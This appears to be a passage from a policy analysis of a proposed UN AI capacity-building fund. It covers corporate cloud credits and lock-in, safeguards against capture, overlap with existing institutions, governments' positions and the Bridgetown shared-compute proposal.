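Contributions meant to gain market access have a more gradual effect. Suppose a company gives a health ministry $10 million in credits for its cloud service, to use over two years. The ministry moves its records there, trains its staff on the company's tools and builds its software around them. When the credits run out, it faces a bill of $5 million a year. Moving to a cheaper supplier would mean rewriting the software and retraining the staff. The gift may also have cost the company much less than $10 million, if the credits were valued at list price and used machines that would have stood idle.

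Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University, argues more broadly in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (2026) that the UN criticises the concentration of AI in a few companies while promoting a kind of development that depends on them. If those companies supply the fund's money, computing, models and training, a country may get more AI without getting more control over it. Local ownership doesn't necessarily help, because a domestic firm's data centre may still run on Nvidia chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models.

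McNeil is wrong to present the AI fund as the Scientific Panel's proposed response to dependence, since the Panel mentioned it only in passing. He also gives no example of a gift making a country more dependent. The larger problem is that his argument applies to much more than gifts. Even if companies gave nothing and governments gave $3 billion in cash, the AI fund would spend much of it on the same chips and cloud services. A country that refused both the donated and the purchased technology would remain without AI, or its citizens would use foreign chatbots on terms their government had no part in setting.

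So it makes more sense to ask how easily a country could change suppliers. Cash is clearly better than credits on that measure, because the country can choose what to buy and change its mind a year later. Downloadable models are better than rented ones for the same reason. Velasco and colleagues take a similar view of independence. They think countries can build it up by adapting foreign technology, without having to make everything themselves.

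They still worry about capture, where a contributor or supplier steers a fund towards its own interests. Their main example is Gavi, where they say the pharmaceutical industry's board seats "kept pricing data opaque". They add that in the first year of Covid-19 vaccination, more than 80% of Pfizer-BioNTech doses went through direct deals with rich countries. These deals bypassed COVAX, the scheme meant to share vaccines among all countries.

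The first claim, if true, is a case of capture, but the study's annexes are inconsistent about it. One notes private influence on Gavi's purchasing, while another describes Gavi's rules on conflicts of interest and public disclosure as comprehensive. The second claim isn't evidence of capture, because Pfizer could sell to the highest bidder whether or not any drug company sat on Gavi's board. It is instead a warning that suppliers' goodwill is unreliable when rich customers want the same scarce product, and I think that matters more for AI.

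### Safeguards against capture

The best argument for accepting company support anyway is that it would be fast. A new data centre takes years to build, and many tier 0 countries lack the steady power to run one. The large cloud companies already have machines running and could open an account for a ministry within days. The shared regional pools of chips that participants proposed in Bridgetown would take longer, because someone would first have to buy and house the chips. Universities and governments could lend some of their computing sooner, though probably not much.

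This is a strong case for using companies' computers but a weaker one for accepting free use of them, because the AI fund could rent the same machines just as quickly if it had cash. Free credits would be hard to refuse only if the cash didn't arrive. Present evidence suggests that this is quite likely, so the rules for accepting credits matter.

Guterres proposes publishing all contributions. If a company gave a ministry $10 million in credits, the public would learn of the gift, but not how the company had valued the credits or what the ministry would pay afterwards. Velasco and colleagues go further, calling for price audits and for contracts to be published within 72 hours. Those two rules would let other suppliers see the prices and terms they had to compete with.

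The 20% limit on votes that Velasco and colleagues propose would help keep a single donor from dominating, but it would do little to keep an industry from doing so. Three companies with 20% each would have a majority, and they would probably agree on many questions, such as whether to favour rented computing over local machines. A limit on the combined votes of all companies would prevent this. Under the Digital Cooperation Fund's simpler rule, outside partners who contribute their own resources to its projects help carry out the work but take no part in decisions.

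Their 25% cap on any vendor's share is harder to judge, because they don't say what it is a share of. If it applies to the whole fund, and 40 countries receive equal amounts, one company could be the only supplier in ten of them, and those ten would be as dependent on it as they would be without a cap. If it applies within each country, a ministry with a handful of engineers would have to work with at least four suppliers, which is too many for a small programme. Either way, the cap may not reduce dependence on Nvidia, since four cloud companies could all be using its chips. The cap would do more good if it applied to the whole fund, where it would preserve some competition, and was paired with a rule that every country must be able to move its data and software to another supplier.

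Open bidding is the most useful of these safeguards when the AI fund is buying something. It fails when a company offers its service for free, since no competitor can bid lower. The fund could avoid this problem by comparing costs over five years, including the period after the credits expire. In the earlier example, the free service would cost the ministry $15 million over five years. A rival that charged $2 million a year from the start would cost $10 million and win.

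Credits would do the least harm in short projects that leave little behind, such as a training course or a test of how well several models handle a local language. For a service that stores a clinic's patient records, the AI fund should pay with its own money, or accept credits only if the company agrees in advance on the price after the credits run out and agrees to help move the records elsewhere.

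## Overlap with existing institutions and the division between states

Several organisations already do part of the AI fund's proposed work. One objection is that the fund would duplicate this work, spending money on a board, staff and reviewers to do what these organisations could do with more money from donors. This objection is stronger for some functions than for others.

| Function | Who does it now | What the AI fund could add |
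|---|---|---|
| Lending for power, connections and computing | World Bank and regional development banks | Grants for training and data |
| Skills and standards | International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies | Advanced training, and pay for the people trained |
| Country assessments and programmes | UN Development Programme (UNDP) | Money to act on the findings |
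| Joint UN projects | Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund (Joint SDG Fund) | Grants to governments themselves; staff who know AI |

The overlap is greatest in planning, where governments that want help with a strategy can evidently find it. UNDP has two tools for assessing a country's AI capacity, the UN's education and culture agency UNESCO runs a programme on AI for the public sector, and the UN's digital office now has its own platform for writing strategies. Germany's development agency also trains officials. In the United Nations report, Guterres writes that over 87% of the agency's graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". The figure is hard to take literally because a strategy belongs to a country, and several graduates may be counting the same one.

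ITU's AI Skills Coalition has 50 partners and offers AI literacy courses to the general public, but a free online course won't train someone to keep a computing cluster running or pay that person's salary. Setting standards is ITU's own job, and the AI fund could at most help tier 0 countries send people to the meetings.

The World Bank is a harder case because, although it mostly lends, its arm for the poorest countries also gives grants to governments with heavy debts. The AI fund would therefore not be their only source of grants. The main difference is that the fund's grants could go only to AI, whereas a health or finance minister with a general grant might well choose clinics or schools. Whether donors should rule out that choice depends on whether governments underrate AI or know their own priorities better than donors do.

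### The newer schemes

Since 2025, governments and banks have announced several more sources of money, with mixed results. The largest is the $60 billion fund for Africa, which leaders proposed at a summit in Rwanda in April 2025. More than a year later, Munga (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance* that the fund was "yet to take off". Guterres had already noted that several such announcements did not identify the source of the money.

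The AI 10 Billion Initiative of the African Development Bank and UNDP is further along. It began work with five countries in October 2026 and aims to mobilise at least $1 billion, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026). "Mobilise" usually includes loans and private investment, so much of the $1 billion may not be grants. Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies, started at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million in commitments. It funds open data and tools that anyone can use, but does not equip individual ministries.

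The UN-backed network of AI capacity centres has members, but no one has announced a large budget for it. It launched in Geneva on 5 July 2026 with members from 19 countries and organisations, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立* (2026). Fudan hosts the Chinese centre that led the preparations with centres from Senegal and India, so it is describing its own work. The members plan to develop shared courses, widen access to open computing and data, and exchange research. Five of the signatories Fudan names (Cambodia, Ethiopia, Guinea, Kazakhstan and Senegal) are among the 92 vulnerable states. The network could deliver some of the AI fund's training but would need money to do so.

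Guterres answers the duplication objection by saying that all this money is unevenly distributed. Even a working African fund would leave 48 vulnerable states elsewhere without assured support, and the African Development Bank's new initiative doesn't help them either. But if only those 48 states lack support, the AI fund could be much smaller. An even split among 92 states implies $11 million to $33 million per country, so covering 48 would cost between $520 million and $1.6 billion. The case for the full $3 billion depends on African states still not receiving the money meant for them.

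### A new fund, a window or a platform

Guterres concedes part of the objection. He warns that as schemes multiply, they may duplicate administration and expertise, compete with each other, and finance many pilot projects that nobody expands. He cites the fragmentation of climate finance as a recent example. This seems to count against creating another fund, and there are two cheaper arrangements.

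One option is a "window", an account for a single purpose inside an existing fund. The Joint SDG Fund already has a window for digital transformation, so an AI window could open fairly quickly. The High-level Advisory Body criticized that fund for lacking AI expertise, but a new fund would start with no experts at all. It also criticized the fund for not paying governments directly, but the fund's donors and UN managers could agree to change that. Its complaint that the fund has difficulty raising private money is more serious, because foundations and companies may prefer to put their names on something new. The World Bank could host a window instead, but developing countries might object to its voting system, as they did with the GEF.

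The other is a platform that coordinates funders and has no money to give. Under Guterres's plan, large donors would meet every quarter to share their upcoming commitments. The platform would also keep a list of projects ready for support, develop common measures of results and publish an annual report. Suppose three donors each plan to train officials in Senegal and none plans anything in Samoa. They would find this out before signing, and one of them might switch to Samoa, though none would have to because each would keep control of its own money.

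Persuasion has a poor record in this area. According to Munga, a UN commission on broadband issued more than seventy recommendations over fifteen years but missed its target of getting everyone online. Only 36% of people in Africa use the internet. The comparison is loose because the commission gave advice and did not coordinate donors, but a platform would also have to rely on persuasion if no donor wanted to pay for Samoa.

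A new fund could cover every eligible country under rules written for AI. Agreeing on those rules would take time, which is awkward for a fund meant to finish in two to four years. Guterres would shorten the process by having an existing organisation administer the money, as happens with other UN trust funds. Under that design, the AI fund would be closer to a funding window than its name suggests, and the main new elements would be its steering committee and technical panels.

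He wants the platform whatever the size of the fund, which seems right because it costs little. The choice between a new fund and a window should depend on how much donors pledge. If they offered $100 million for the 48 states, each would get about $2 million, and a separate committee with its own reviewers would be hard to justify. If they offered $3 billion, the extra administrative costs would be small compared with the grants.

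### What governments want

Governments talk about AI at the UN far more than they used to. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reported that AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026. Few governments seem to have talked about the AI fund. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the positions of eleven governments and mentions support for a capacity-building fund only in the Democratic Republic of the Congo's. Others may support such a fund without having made it a main point.

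The other developing countries on that list disagree on many points. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access, which the AI fund could help with. Barbados and South Africa cared more about having a say in the rules. Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI (the most capable models) seriously but feared that a few countries would use them for "gatekeeping". Nigeria's vice president refused to surrender the country's technological future "to paranoia", and Argentina's president opposed any regulation in advance. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models and promised to make AI part of its partnerships with the Global South. India could be a donor to the fund, but that promise sounds like a plan to choose its own partners.

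Even supporters of the AI fund may want different things from it. *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief published by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, suggests that the fund could help pay for data centres. It puts the cost of building them in the Asia-Pacific region at $5 million to $6 million per megawatt at the lower end. At that price, a country's $33 million would build about six megawatts and leave nothing for electricity or staff. Guterres has in mind a few local machines and rented computing, so a government expecting a national data centre would be disappointed.

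The United States is the clearest opponent of a larger UN role. On 23 September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A day earlier, President Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. Kratsios had already rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

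None of these remarks was about the AI fund, which would not regulate anyone. A government could oppose UN rules and still pay to train engineers in Lesotho. But Guterres presents minimum AI capacity partly as preparation for developing "international AI norms and standards", so an official who opposes such norms has a reason not to pay for it. The US government does cooperate on narrower terms, having made a limited deal with China on AI incidents and backed the Indo-Pacific scheme.

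China is friendlier to the UN but is also building its own institutions. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, as Mills (2026) reported in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. Fudan's centre trains officials from the Global South and, by its own account, led the planning of the UN network's temporary secretariat and detailed rules. These offers are useful and available to governments now, but they also let China choose the teachers and the curriculum.

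European governments mostly support international action, but their priorities differ. Finland and Norway are campaigning for testing and control of frontier models, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed their call by November, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). After the Bridgetown summit, Finland also wanted AI's benefits shared more evenly, as Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reported. President Macron of France wants every region to have its own computing power and models, and to be able to audit the systems it uses. The UK plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. Germany has added a centre to the UN network. All of this is compatible with the AI fund but has not yet produced a pledge, while the European Union has launched €200 billion of its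 own AI investment.

### The Bridgetown proposal

Participants in Barbados in November 2026 proposed regional pools of processors, which might suit more of these governments than a general fund would. Governments, companies and philanthropies would jointly provide countries with a basic level of computing power. Countries that mainly want access would get some access, and nobody would have to accept new rules.

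Sharing processors can save countries a lot of money. Suppose ten countries each need 50 processors for five weeks a year to adapt models to their languages. If they take turns, they can share one cluster of 50 processors. Ten national clusters would need 500 processors, which would sit idle most of the year. The saving is much smaller for a service that runs all day, such as a health advice line, because all ten countries need it at once. A shared cluster can also be built where the electricity supply is steady.

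But one country has to host the machines, and its neighbours would depend on it. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said at the summit that every country should be able to use AI on its own terms. A government that worries about an American company cutting off its access could worry about a neighbour doing the same. Members would therefore need a treaty or contract that guarantees their computing time and protects their data.

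The AI fund could pay for a pool more easily than a bank that lends to one government at a time. The summit's call for investment does not commit anyone to invest, because the organisers had planned no negotiated outcome.

### Would the fund make global rules more legitimate?

Guterres and others also give a political reason for the AI fund, which goes beyond clinics and farms. It has three steps:

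1. Rules on AI bind better when all states have helped to shape them.
2. To help shape them, a state needs people who understand AI.
3. The AI fund would pay for those people.

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, defend shared rule-making. They accept that the OECD and G7, two groups of mostly rich countries, can set technical standards faster, but think the resulting rules would reflect the power of a few. The UN's advantage is that every state is a member. Climate and biodiversity governance offers some precedent. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific assessments can spur countries to act together when they are both politically legitimate and scientifically credible.

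Broad participation cannot replace the consent of the states that matter most, though. Camelli and de Mooij cite an ITU finding that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. If the United States and China rejected a rule on training frontier models, the agreement of 190 other states would change little. Broad participation helps more when states set conditions as buyers. Mottley wants governments to be able to shut off a foreign model in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". A company could ignore this demand from Barbados alone, but would find it harder to ignore the same demand from sixty countries.

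The need for expertise is real but easy to exaggerate. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 had never before joined a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica. Those countries attended without the AI fund. A South Centre paper points to more mundane obstacles, such as visas and the cost of meetings in Geneva and New York.

Expertise matters more when a government has to judge a technical claim or respond to an attack. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that many countries cannot test models developed elsewhere. According to a World Bank report he cited, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Countries can share some knowledge, since anyone can read the Scientific Panel's reports and a regional bloc can send one team of negotiators. But someone still has to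 check how a model behaves in the local language and how a proposed rule would affect local firms.

This would cost far less than the $3 billion target. If each of the 92 vulnerable states employed five specialists at $100,000 a year (an invented but generous figure), the total would be $46 million a year, or $184 million over four years, about 6% of the target. Guterres could answer that officials learn by running real systems, which requires computing and data as well as salaries. Even so, the legitimacy argument supports a modest programme of staff and testing much better than it supports the whole fund.

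One objection is that expertise does not bring power. The Global Dialogue is not a negotiating forum, so better briefing can improve a delegate's speech there but cannot change any rules. Camelli and de Mooij themselves fear that small states will have to bargain with companies whose technical advantages give them political influence. Other kinds of leverage may matter more than expertise. In General Assembly speeches, the Democratic Republic of the Congo linked AI infrastructure to its cobalt, and South Africa also brought up minerals.

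This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because leverage is more useful to a government that knows what to ask for. A minister selling cobalt could demand computing time in return, but would need someone to say how much is useful and whether the contract guarantees it. Evidence can also put some pressure on a company by itself. If a national laboratory shows that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Haitian Creole, the company has to respond to the finding or explain why it won't.

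The other objection is that a fund run by donors could reproduce the inequality it is supposed to reduce. The same governments that negotiate with a country over AI rules would help decide whether its negotiators got paid. If the country's regulator drafted a law that a large donor's companies disliked, the regulator might worry about losing next year's grant even if the donor made no threat.

This kind of dependence already exists, however, and is often worse when a single government or company pays for the training. A pooled fund makes it harder for one donor to punish a country, provided that recipients have real votes. That protection is probably too weak for regulators and negotiators. The AI fund should commit their salaries for the whole grant period at the start, so that no donor can have them cut after reading a draft law.
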